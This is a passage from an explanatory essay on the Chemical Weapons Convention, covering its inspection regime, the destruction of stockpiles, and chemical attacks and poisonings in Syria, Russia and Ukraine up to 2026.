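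They are probably right about what governments felt able to say, but the taboo did little to protect people in Sardasht and Halabja. Asadzade argues that the world's passivity emboldened Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein. The timing fits, since the attacks grew heavier after each mild statement from the UN Security Council. But Iraq was also making more gas and at times losing ground, so it might have escalated anyway.

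The amount of harm does not explain how governments reacted to chemical attacks. They largely ignored the attacks in Yemen, and after Halabja they held a conference but punished nobody. In both cases, countries that could have punished the violator wanted something from it, as Britain and France had wanted Italy's help against Germany in 1936.

Iraq kept its chemical weapons until it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and by 1994 UN inspectors had overseen the destruction of 22,000 filled munitions and 690 tons of agent.

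## The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and how its inspections work

UN inspectors could enter Iraq's chemical factories after 1991 because Iraq had lost a war. The Chemical Weapons Convention extended inspections to countries that had not been defeated. Its members promise never to develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, to destroy any they own, and to admit foreign inspectors to military sites and private chemical plants. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) is about 175 pages long, compared with one page for the Geneva Protocol.

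### Why a ban on possession took so long

A gas attack leaves victims and residues, so outsiders have some chance of detecting when a ban on use is broken. To check a ban on possession, inspectors have to look inside other countries' factories and tell weapons from ordinary industrial chemicals. The experts at Washington in 1922 thought this could not be done.

The Trench traces the general purpose criterion to the League of Nations, whose technical committees worked it out in the years after 1925. The criterion judges a chemical by what its owner means to do with it. The complete version first appeared in the draft treaty for the disarmament conference of 1932–34. *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* suggests that this conference would have led to a comprehensive ban if it had succeeded. It failed while Japan was expanding in China and European countries were rearming.

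So the definition existed almost sixty years before the treaty. Governments still lacked an inspection system they would all accept and a reason to give up the option of retaliating with chemical weapons. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, largely because the other did.

Chemical weapons returned to the international agenda in the late 1960s, when the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam led many governments to want a stronger treaty than the Geneva Protocol. In 1971 negotiators agreed on a separate ban on biological weapons, without inspections, and left gas for later because armies valued it more and few governments would give it up on trust. American and Soviet diplomats held private talks on gas from 1976 to 1980 but could not agree on verification, because the Americans wanted on-site inspectors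 and Soviet officials regarded them as spies.

### What unlocked the talks

In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a full US draft treaty in Geneva. The negotiations then intensified, according to *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. The draft would have let inspectors visit government chemical sites at short notice, and governments would have had no right to refuse. Critics suspected that the Reagan administration expected Moscow to reject the draft, which would have helped the administration get money from Congress for new chemical weapons.

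In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted the American proposal for mandatory inspections. That October Soviet officials showed foreign diplomats their chemical munitions at Shikhany, a testing ground near the Volga. The Americans then began to doubt the proposal because it would also let foreign inspectors into their own defence plants. By 1991 they wanted host governments to have more control over what inspectors saw.

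Shevardnadze made his concession seven months before the attack on Halabja, so the attack cannot explain it. Iraq's earlier attacks may have contributed. But in December 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also accepted American inspectors at missile sites under a nuclear treaty. This suggests he had changed his mind about inspections in general, probably because he wanted a cheaper arms race and better relations with the West.

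The end of the Cold War also removed the main use for the two largest stockpiles, those of the United States and the Soviet Union. In June 1990 the two governments agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, before any global treaty required it.

The Iran–Iraq War did more to change the interests of the chemical industry. American chemical firms had campaigned against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s. By the late 1980s, journalists and investigators had exposed Western companies that sold Iraq and Libya the means to make gas. Firms had little to gain from this trade, and they feared scandal and a patchwork of export controls, so many decided to help write the rules. Industry representatives met officials from dozens of countries at Canberra in September 1989, and companies let governments practise inspections at their plants. Without this help, negotiators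 would have struggled to design inspections that private firms could tolerate.

The Gulf War of early 1991 seems to have removed the last big American reservation about the treaty. The United States had insisted on keeping a small part of its stockpile until every country capable of making gas had joined, and on its right to retaliate with gas. President Bush dropped both demands in May 1991, less than three months after the fighting ended. His forces had just beaten an army that had gas without using any themselves, which made it easier to argue that the United States did not need gas to answer a gas attack, though Bush also wanted to finish the treaty by 1992.

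Negotiators completed the text that year, and 130 countries signed it in Paris in January 1993. The shock of Iraq's attacks clearly contributed, but the talks had been under way for years and could not have succeeded while Moscow rejected inspectors. This supports Chatham House's view that crises speed up existing efforts and rarely create them. It also explains why the gas attacks in Yemen in the 1960s, when neither superpower was ready to give up its own gas, produced nothing comparable.

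Self-interest also helped the treaty through the American Senate, which had blocked the Protocol for half a century. The Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the sixty-fifth country ratified it, whether or not the United States joined. Countries that had not joined would have no say in running the inspections and would face limits on trade in some chemicals. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, five days before the treaty took effect.

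### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Convention defines chemical weapons by a general purpose criterion, under which toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes. These purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, police work and protection against gas, according to the treaty text on PacLII, a legal database. The University of Oslo's copy of the treaty defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

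Under the Convention, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended use, so chlorine is legal at a waterworks but not in a bomb. A hospital laboratory might justify a few grams of a nerve agent for medical research, but not a tonne. Shells and other devices specifically designed to spread toxic chemicals count as weapons even when they are empty. This definition avoids the problem that troubled the delegates of 1899, who had to decide which shells had gas as their "sole object", and it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

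The criterion cannot tell inspectors where to go, however. For that the Convention has three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by danger and by how much industry needs them. A separate category covers large plants that make organic chemicals, meaning most compounds of carbon, because many of these plants could switch to making weapons. The OPCW (2025) counted the sites open to inspection at the end of 2024 and the inspections that year:

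| Category | Examples | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some legitimate uses, but not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3: made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 374 | 10 |
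| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | 4,441 | 137 |

The ban also covers weapons made from chemicals that are on none of the lists, such as chlorine. Members can change the lists, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, after one was used in an attack in Britain the year before.

### Declarations

Each government sets up a national authority, an office that collects information from companies and deals with the OPCW. *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority (NACWC), explains that a new member has 30 days to submit its first declaration. The government must state whether it has chemical weapons or has had factories for making them. It must also report old shells on its territory and the kinds of tear gas it keeps.

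After that, governments report every year on what their chemical firms did in the past year and plan to do in the next. They also report imports and exports, so that the OPCW can compare the seller's figures with the buyer's. Of 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that governments declared for 2023, 567 (70 per cent) had mismatched figures. Many of these are probably bookkeeping differences, such as a cargo that left port in December and arrived in January, but with so many mismatches, a real diversion would be hard to notice.

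### An inspection at a civilian plant

Suppose a British company uses 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. Iraq used the same liquid to make mustard gas, and a tonne of it can in theory yield about 1.3 tonnes of the agent. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2 of the Convention. Under the Verification Annex, which sets out the detailed procedures, a plant must declare this chemical if it handles more than one tonne a year, and is open to routine inspection if it handles more than ten.

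The company uses a secure online database to tell the British national authority the plant's location and owner, the amounts it bought, used and sold, and the purpose. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the authority must report past activity to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year, and planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins. In 2025 nine British organisations declared past work with Schedule 2 chemicals.

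The OPCW decides which plants to visit, partly by how much risk they pose. At its 2024 rate, it would visit a given Schedule 2 plant about once every five or six years. The British authority gets at least 48 hours' notice, and its officials meet the inspectors and accompany them. The visit may last up to 96 hours. The average Schedule 2 inspection in 2024 used 18 inspector-days, or about four people for four or five days.

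Inspectors may see the delivery and storage areas for thiodiglycol, the pipes that carry it, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment. They compare the plant with its declaration and check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. They also check the company's records against its stock. If the company bought 50 tonnes, used 46 to make ink and has four in its tanks, the figures balance. If the tanks hold only one tonne, the managers have to explain where the other three went.

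Inspectors can also ask for samples, but they did so at only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. Laboratory work takes time and equipment, and companies worry that it might reveal their formulas.

The company has several protections for its trade secrets:

- Plant staff normally take the samples and photographs themselves, while the inspectors watch.
- The company can ask for the analysis to look only for chemicals on the schedules, so that the instrument does not give away the ink's recipe.
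- For Schedule 2 plants, the government and the OPCW usually negotiate a facility agreement, which settles in advance where inspectors go and how they handle documents.
- OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.
- The government sees a draft of the report and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential details that have nothing to do with weapons.

The national authority has to protect inspected companies as well as regulate them. In India, it negotiates facility agreements, coordinates OPCW inspections and safeguards confidential information, according to the official explanation of the country's law on Indian Kanoon, a legal database.

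In 2025 OPCW inspectors made five visits in Britain, to three makers of organic chemicals and two sites at Porton Down. One Porton Down site makes small amounts of Schedule 1 agents for defence research, and the other destroys old chemical weapons. The department reports that all five visits ended without unresolved issues. Routine inspections mostly correct incomplete declarations. Worldwide in 2024, inspectors recorded no serious doubts about any plant's compliance, but 108 visits led them to ask for more information in declarations and 11 raised issues that needed follow-up.

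### Challenge inspections

Routine inspectors visit only sites that governments have declared. To reach other sites, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it. Negotiators chose this rule so that a few allies of the accused state could not block an inspection.

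The Verification Annex sets a tight timetable:

- The Council has 12 hours to stop the request. The host government learns which site the team will inspect at least 12 hours before the team lands.
- On arrival the team presents its mandate. If the host does not accept the boundary that the accuser requested, the two sides negotiate one, and the team can meanwhile watch the exits.
- The host must let the team inside the boundary within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
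- The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours.

Inside the boundary, the host can use "managed access", a compromise that grew out of American and British worries about their own secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, or limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a weapon.

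No government had requested a challenge inspection as of October 2025. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention during the treaty's first five years but did not request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition that bombed Syria in April 2018 should have requested one instead.

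Governments have understandable reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection of another country. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and the accused may respond by demanding to inspect the accuser's own laboratories. If inspectors find nothing, a country that is cheating can claim that they have cleared it. The host can also have five days between learning of the site and letting the team in, long enough to move a small stock of weapons, although removing every trace is harder. In 1992 scientists found remains of sarin and mustard gas in soil from a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had bombed four years earlier.

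Members also have milder options. Under Article IX of the treaty, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a government can ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation. If the answer does not settle its doubts within 60 days, the government can request a special meeting of all members. The threat of a challenge inspection may still discourage some cheating, but nobody can measure that effect, and the threat probably weakens the longer governments go without requesting one.

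### Investigations of alleged use

A member that believes someone has used chemical weapons can ask the OPCW to investigate. Inspectors interview victims and doctors, and collect soil, weapon fragments, and blood or urine. They send the samples to laboratories that have passed the OPCW's regular tests. At the end of 2024 the OPCW had approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries for environmental samples, and 18 in 14 countries for samples from the body. Separate laboratories can analyse the same sample independently, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss the result as one country's opinion.

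If the suspect is not a member, or controls the territory where the attack happened, governments ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and the OPCW can lend its staff and equipment. This procedure grew out of the missions to Iran in the 1980s. Members have preferred less formal missions to the full investigation the Convention provides for, and the OPCW has relied on such missions in Syria and Ukraine.

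### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States, and one that asked the OPCW not to name it, which most experts take to be South Korea. Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of this. NACWC puts the amount in the most dangerous category at 70,493 tonnes. Members also declared 417,833 empty munitions and other devices.

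The Convention forbids governments to dump chemical weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits, as armies had often done before. Most destruction plants burned the agent in incinerators or broke it down with other chemicals. Inspectors checked the weapons against the country's declaration, watched them go into the plant and confirmed that nothing came out intact. Countries also had to destroy their chemical weapons factories or convert them to peaceful use. Fourteen countries declared 97 factories, destroyed 74 and converted 23.

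Destroying the stockpiles took much longer than negotiators had expected. Members had until 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Albania, which had a tiny stockpile, missed the 2007 deadline by some weeks, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. The delays came more from safety, cost and local opposition to incinerators than from any wish to keep the weapons. The verified destruction is strong evidence that inspection can support disarmament, at least when owners no longer want the weapons.

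The Convention also covers chemical weapons left over from earlier wars. By the end of 2024, 19 countries had declared 157,445 old munitions, some of them from the First World War, and had reported destroying about 78 per cent. China had declared 153,677 items that Japan abandoned there, of which 118,620 had been destroyed. According to the Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), Chinese diplomats complained in November 2026 that Japan had missed its deadlines.

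### Who is outside, and what inspectors miss

Four countries remained outside the Convention in September 2025. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Egypt, which gassed Yemeni villages in the 1960s, has long linked its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons. South Korean officials believe that North Korea holds thousands of tonnes of gas, but the OPCW has no right to inspect the country. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with the four countries. This ban gives the four some reason to join, but it has not been enough.

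The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in member states by August 2025, but at its 2024 rate it would need more than thirty years to visit every plant in the largest category once. It made 241 industry inspections a year before the Covid pandemic, 80 in 2021 and 200 in 2024. India (2025) told other members that only 210 were planned for 2026, and urged a return to 241 in 2027. Small laboratories below the reporting thresholds get no routine visits, although a few kilograms of a nerve agent could kill many people.

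Inspectors also cannot see intentions. A plant that makes pesticides legally may have the equipment and staff to make nerve agents later, and the Convention allows it to keep them. A government could also design a new agent whose ingredients are on no schedule. This would violate the Convention, but nothing in the government's declarations would show it.

Syria showed how far a government can mislead inspectors even when they suspect it. After it joined in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of agent, and the OPCW verified that all of it was destroyed. Inspectors kept finding gaps, and Syria amended its declaration twenty times, adding a production plant and six agents it had left out. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had raised were still open. Inspectors did not have a government willing to help them search until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December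 2024. In August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the stock that Assad's officials had hidden.

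## 2012 to 2026: chemical attacks under the Convention

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 to avoid being bombed. In July 2012, during the second year of its civil war, a foreign ministry spokesman all but admitted that the government had chemical weapons and promised to use them only against foreign attackers. A month later President Obama said moving or using large quantities of such weapons would cross a "red line" and might bring the United States into the war.

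### Ghouta

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. UN inspectors were already in the city because the Syrian government had asked the UN to look into an earlier attack that it blamed on the rebels. They reached Ghouta five days later and found sarin in the soil and in most of the blood samples they took. Like the specialists who went to Iran in 1984, they had no authority to say who was responsible. The United States, Britain and France blamed President Assad's forces, which had both the sarin and the rockets. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels but never produced convincing evidence.

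Nobody knows how many people died at Ghouta. The American government counted 1,429, at least 426 of them children, and this is the source of the usual figure of 1,400. British intelligence said at least 350. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths among about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve agent poisoning at hospitals it supported, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights counted 502 dead. The lower figures leave out people who died at home or were never identified, so the American number could still be right. But the Americans never published a full account of how they reached it, and the true toll may be well below 1,400. Even by the lowest count, Ghouta was the deadliest gas attack since Halabja.

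Obama prepared air strikes and then hesitated. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against taking part, and two days later Obama asked Congress for approval, which he looked unlikely to get. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry how Assad could avoid the strikes. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that he never would. Russia took up the idea the same day. Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026) reports that Syria agreed to give up its stock because Russia and the United States pressed it to and because it wanted to avert the strikes. Syria submitted its accession to the Convention on 14 September, 24 days after the chemical attack.

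Ghouta is good evidence that a disaster can produce restraint quickly, but other conditions helped a great deal. The treaty, the definition of a chemical weapon and a trained inspectorate already existed, so diplomats only had to agree on a timetable, which fits Chatham House's view of crises. The threat of force frightened Assad, and Russia wanted to protect its ally from an American attack. After Halabja, nobody threatened Iraq, and there was no treaty against possession for it to join.

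### Disarmament and the attacks that followed

The Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously on 27 September 2013. No country had given up a large chemical arsenal during a war before. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the declared chemicals out of the port of Latakia, and the last load left in June 2014. In the Mediterranean, an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material.

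Chemical attacks resumed in April 2014, before the last load of Syria's declared chemicals had left the country. Government helicopters began dropping cylinders of chlorine on rebel-held towns. Syria did not have to hand over its chlorine, which is legal for civilian uses. The government had also secretly kept some sarin, or the means to make it. On 4 April 2017 an aircraft bombed the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin and killed more than 80 people.

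The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war by early 2019, most of them after Ghouta. It attributed about 98 per cent to the government and the rest to the Islamic State group. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, sees the government's attacks as part of Assad's desperate attempt to stay in power. Chlorine killed few people in most attacks, but like the gas in Yemen it could drive civilians out of places that bombs had not emptied. Disarmament deprived Assad of most of his nerve agents and probably prevented attacks as deadly as Ghouta, but he kept using gas.

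### Who may name the culprit

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas. Russia rejected the findings against its ally and called the team's methods unprofessional. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the team's work. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed three resolutions that would have extended the team's mandate, and the team closed.

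Western governments turned to force and to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. Three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it believed the aircraft had flown from. On 7 April 2018 chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, and a week later American, British and French forces struck three sites they linked to Syria's chemical programme. The Security Council had authorised neither operation, so these governments broke international law to enforce the ban on chemical weapons.

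The first strike did not stop the attacks. After the second, reports of gas attacks almost stopped, although the United States accused Syria of one more chlorine attack, in May 2019. The missiles may have deterred Assad, but by the summer of 2018 he had also retaken the suburbs of Damascus and much of the south, and had less need for gas.

In June 2018 members of the Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its new team concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders at Douma. Two former OPCW inspectors had disputed the organisation's earlier account, and Russia often cited them. The team's fifth report, published in early 2026, covered a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. According to the *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the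 OPCW, 2026), the team found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a cylinder that injured dozens of civilians, and that only Syrian and Russian forces controlled the airspace.

In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before. The suspension did Assad little harm, and his chemical programme ended only when rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government worked with the OPCW, and in July 2026 members restored Syria's vote. That October Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who had succeeded Arias as head of the OPCW, visited Damascus. Koblentz describes her visit as a sign of how far the clean-up had come.

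### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in the English city of Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Someone had smeared his front door handle with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The Skripals survived, as did a police officer who fell ill. In July Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with Skripal, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the same agent.

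The OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers, and more than twenty countries expelled well over a hundred Russian diplomats. Russia denied involvement and offered several other explanations. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation.

Alexei Navalny, Putin's best-known opponent in Russia, fell ill on a flight in August 2020, and doctors in Berlin treated him. Laboratories in several countries found another Novichok. The OPCW noted that this version was not on the Convention's lists, though members had added other Novichoks the year before, so only the general purpose criterion made it illegal. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia under the Convention, and The Trench records that 55 members then issued a joint statement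 about the poisoning. Russia answered with questions of its own.

By then Navalny had returned to Russia and been imprisoned. He died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that he had been poisoned in custody with epibatidine, a toxin found in the skin of South American frogs, and that Russia had had the means and the opportunity. Russia denied it.

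These were secret murders and attempted murders, and the killers may have chosen poison because it can pass for illness. They are weak evidence about whether armies feel free to use gas. But according to Britain and its allies, Russia used a banned nerve agent a few months after declaring in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile.

### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought gas back to trench warfare. According to Ukraine, chemical attacks were rare at first and multiplied after the end of 2023, when Russian troops received a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo. Drones drop these and an older type, the K-51, into trenches and dugouts. Russian soldiers also build their own devices. The grenades contain irritants, mostly CS and a related tear gas called CN. The gas is meant to drive soldiers into the open, where ordinary weapons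 can kill them.

Kyiv's totals therefore mostly count tear gas munitions. Ukrinform's *Ukraine presents to OPCW evidence of Russia's gross violations* reported more than 6,900 cases in the two years to February 2025. The total rose to over 9,000 by that July, 12,500 by March 2026 and about 14,000 by November. If these rounded totals are comparable, Russian troops used such munitions about 440 times a month in the eight months before March 2026 and about 190 times a month in the eight months after. Yet in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 13,300 cases of russia's use of chemical agents on the battlefield* (2026), a Ukrainian colonel described the use as consistently high in the first half of the year. The figures may depend as much on how well units report attacks as on how many attacks occur.

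Few of the victims die from the gas itself. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) reports Ukraine's estimate that soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of the 14,000 cases. By July 2025, Kyiv had attributed three deaths directly to chemicals. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reports that far more soldiers have died after gas forced them from cover. These deaths are the best answer to the claim that tear gas is harmless in war, because an army that drives soldiers out with gas and then fires on them is using the gas to kill.

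#### What the OPCW confirmed

Ukraine asked the OPCW for help, and by mid-2025 OPCW experts had produced three reports. The first, OPCW (2024), concerns an incident at a border guard position near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Five men heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. The soldier who went to look smelled something pungent, began to salivate and left with streaming eyes. Two days later Ukrainian investigators collected a metal canister marked RG-Vo, soil from a dark stain beside it and a control sample from about ten metres away.

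The OPCW team interviewed witnesses, checked photo and video metadata, and concluded that the chain of custody was intact. Two laboratories independently found CS in the canister and the stained soil. The second report, which OPCW (2025) announced in February, found CS in samples from three incidents in October 2024, and the third again found CS in grenades from the front.

None of the reports identified who had used the grenades. The OPCW's staff said their task "was never to look at where the grenades came from" (quoted in Rozei 2025, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). They had come at Ukraine's request to give technical help, which is a narrower job than an investigation. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, points out that Kyiv could instead ask for assistance under Article X of the Convention.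 That article explicitly covers riot control agents in war and would lead to an OPCW investigation.

Ukraine investigated the Illinka case itself and sent its report to all members on 17 November 2026. Meduza, citing the Associated Press, calls it the first investigation to link the CS to the Russian military. The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a drone dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. The OPCW said that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, which does not amount to endorsing the conclusion. Ukrinform reported the same week that Ukrainian prosecutors had named a Russian colonel as a suspect in ordering the use of chemical weapons.

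#### Chloropicrin

A more serious accusation is that Russia has used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War now used mainly as a pesticide. The United States first made this accusation in May 2024. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian troops commonly used both tear gas and chloropicrin, with the support of military leaders. Reuters' *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025) quotes the head of Dutch military intelligence as saying that his service had observed this itself.

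The agencies have not published their evidence, the OPCW confirmed only the tear gas CS in its three reports, and Reuters could not verify that either side had used banned chemicals. The evidence for tear gas is therefore strong, but accepting the chloropicrin claim means trusting several governments that support Ukraine, though the agencies had no obvious need to invent it. If the agencies are right, Alva Myrdal's 1969 warning that armies that start with tear gas may move on to worse chemicals has come true in Ukraine.

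#### Russia's answer

Russia denies using chemical weapons. TASS's *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev's chemical provocation against Russia* (2024) reports that in November 2024 its foreign ministry accused OPCW staff of taking part in a Ukrainian scheme. The following spring its diplomats alleged discrepancies in the second report and questioned the custody of the samples. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, dismissed Kyiv's 79-page report, saying it rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. His objection does not affect the laboratory results, but it does bear on who dropped the grenade, which the OPCW left open.

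Meduza reported in May 2023 that a Kremlin-backed news channel had described Russian troops using tear gas grenades on Ukrainians, which makes Russia's denials harder to believe.

Russia also accuses Ukraine. In July 2026 the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that Russia had sent the OPCW evidence of smoke grenades containing chloropicrin in Ukrainian positions. Tarabrin repeated the charge at the members' annual conference in November. The Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW calls such claims disinformation and says Russia avoids the Convention's means of checking them. The second point is fair, because Russia, like any member, could demand a challenge inspection in Ukraine.

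### The OPCW runs short of money

The organisation that would have to settle such disputes entered December 2026 without enough money for its ordinary work. On 23 November, Dallafior told members that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the main cause was the United States, the largest contributor, not paying its full share for the year. Dallafior planned to pause operations in December to take stock, which could halt the destruction of munitions in Syria.

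Koblentz reports that Washington had also stopped its separate funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. This came just as inspectors finally had a cooperative government in Syria. The United States had proposed the Geneva Protocol, drafted much of the Convention and threatened war over Ghouta, but it weakened the Convention simply by leaving a bill unpaid.

### Is the taboo eroding?

Price judges a taboo by how violators explain themselves and how others respond, and by that test it has survived. Assad denied every attack, and so has Russia. Neither has argued, as Germans did in 1915 and Senator Reed did in 1926, that gas is a legitimate or even humane weapon. Russia's counter-accusations also presuppose that using chloropicrin is shameful. The threats of war over Ghouta and the votes that have kept Russia off the OPCW's Executive Council support Price's point about outrage. Krychkovska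 (2025) reports in *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that Russia lost the vote for the third year running, while Ukraine won a seat with 99 votes.

But a denial also helps the violator, even as it pays respect to the rule. In survey experiments on military aggression and human rights abuses, Americans became less willing to punish a foreign government after reading its denial. The effect disappeared when an international organisation contradicted the denial. If people react to gas attacks in the same way, a violator who can keep investigators from naming him can escape most of the punishment, which would help explain Russia's vetoes in 2017. The taboo can therefore protect fewer and fewer people even while everyone still professes it.

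The political scientist Michelle Bentley argues that politicians use the taboo strategically, to advance policies they want for other reasons, and that applying it to Syria made the war worse. The American response concentrated on chemical weapons, while Assad's forces killed far more people with bullets, shells and barrel bombs. The disarmament deal also made Assad a partner whose cooperation other governments needed. Her first argument is compatible with a strong taboo, since politicians can only exploit a norm that their audience holds. Her second is harder to answer, because Obama's red line may well have suggested to Assad that other methods of killing would go unpunished. But nobody can show that outsiders would have done more for Syrians without the taboo.

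In 2025 several officials and analysts warned that the norm was weakening. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that Russia's use of chemical weapons was becoming "more normalized, standardized, and widespread". There is good evidence for this among Russian troops, because drones, purpose-made grenades and thousands of incidents require supplies and training. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's deputy envoy to the OPCW made the same argument about logistics and orders, and asked other members to speak out too.

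Few governments have publicly called on Russia to stop. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that 34 countries and the European Union did so in a joint statement on 25 November 2026. That is fewer than one member in five, and fewer than the 55 countries that spoke up for Navalny in 2021. Ukraine's 99 votes suggest that more governments disapprove than will say so in public, perhaps because they trade with Russia or see the war as Europe's quarrel. Scandinavian governments kept quiet about Yemen in the 1960s for similar reasons.

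The ban has eroded most visibly for tear gas. Police everywhere use it, so its use on soldiers shocks people less than sarin does, and the United States defended that use for years. No army has been shown to have used nerve agents on a battlefield since Khan Shaykhun. But the Convention banned tear gas in war partly so that soldiers under attack would not have to judge which gas was coming. Drone operators now break that rule several times a day, so it is no longer a bright line, even if the rule against sarin still is.

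#### What people say when nobody is listening

Large majorities oppose chemical weapons in opinion polls, but people may give the answer they think respectable. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, tested this with a list experiment. They randomly assigned respondents to see either a list of ordinary statements or the same list plus one about supporting chemical weapons. Respondents reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody revealed an opinion about any single one. If the second group's average were 0.2 higher, about 20 per cent would support using the weapons. The researchers then compared this estimate with the answers to a direct question.

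In three such experiments, an estimated 10 to 17 per cent of Americans misrepresented their views on chemical weapons when asked directly. These estimates are rough and assume that the extra item does not change how people answer the others. The experiments also did not measure opinion among Russians or Syrians. Still, because all three found misrepresentation, some of the public opposition is probably insincere.

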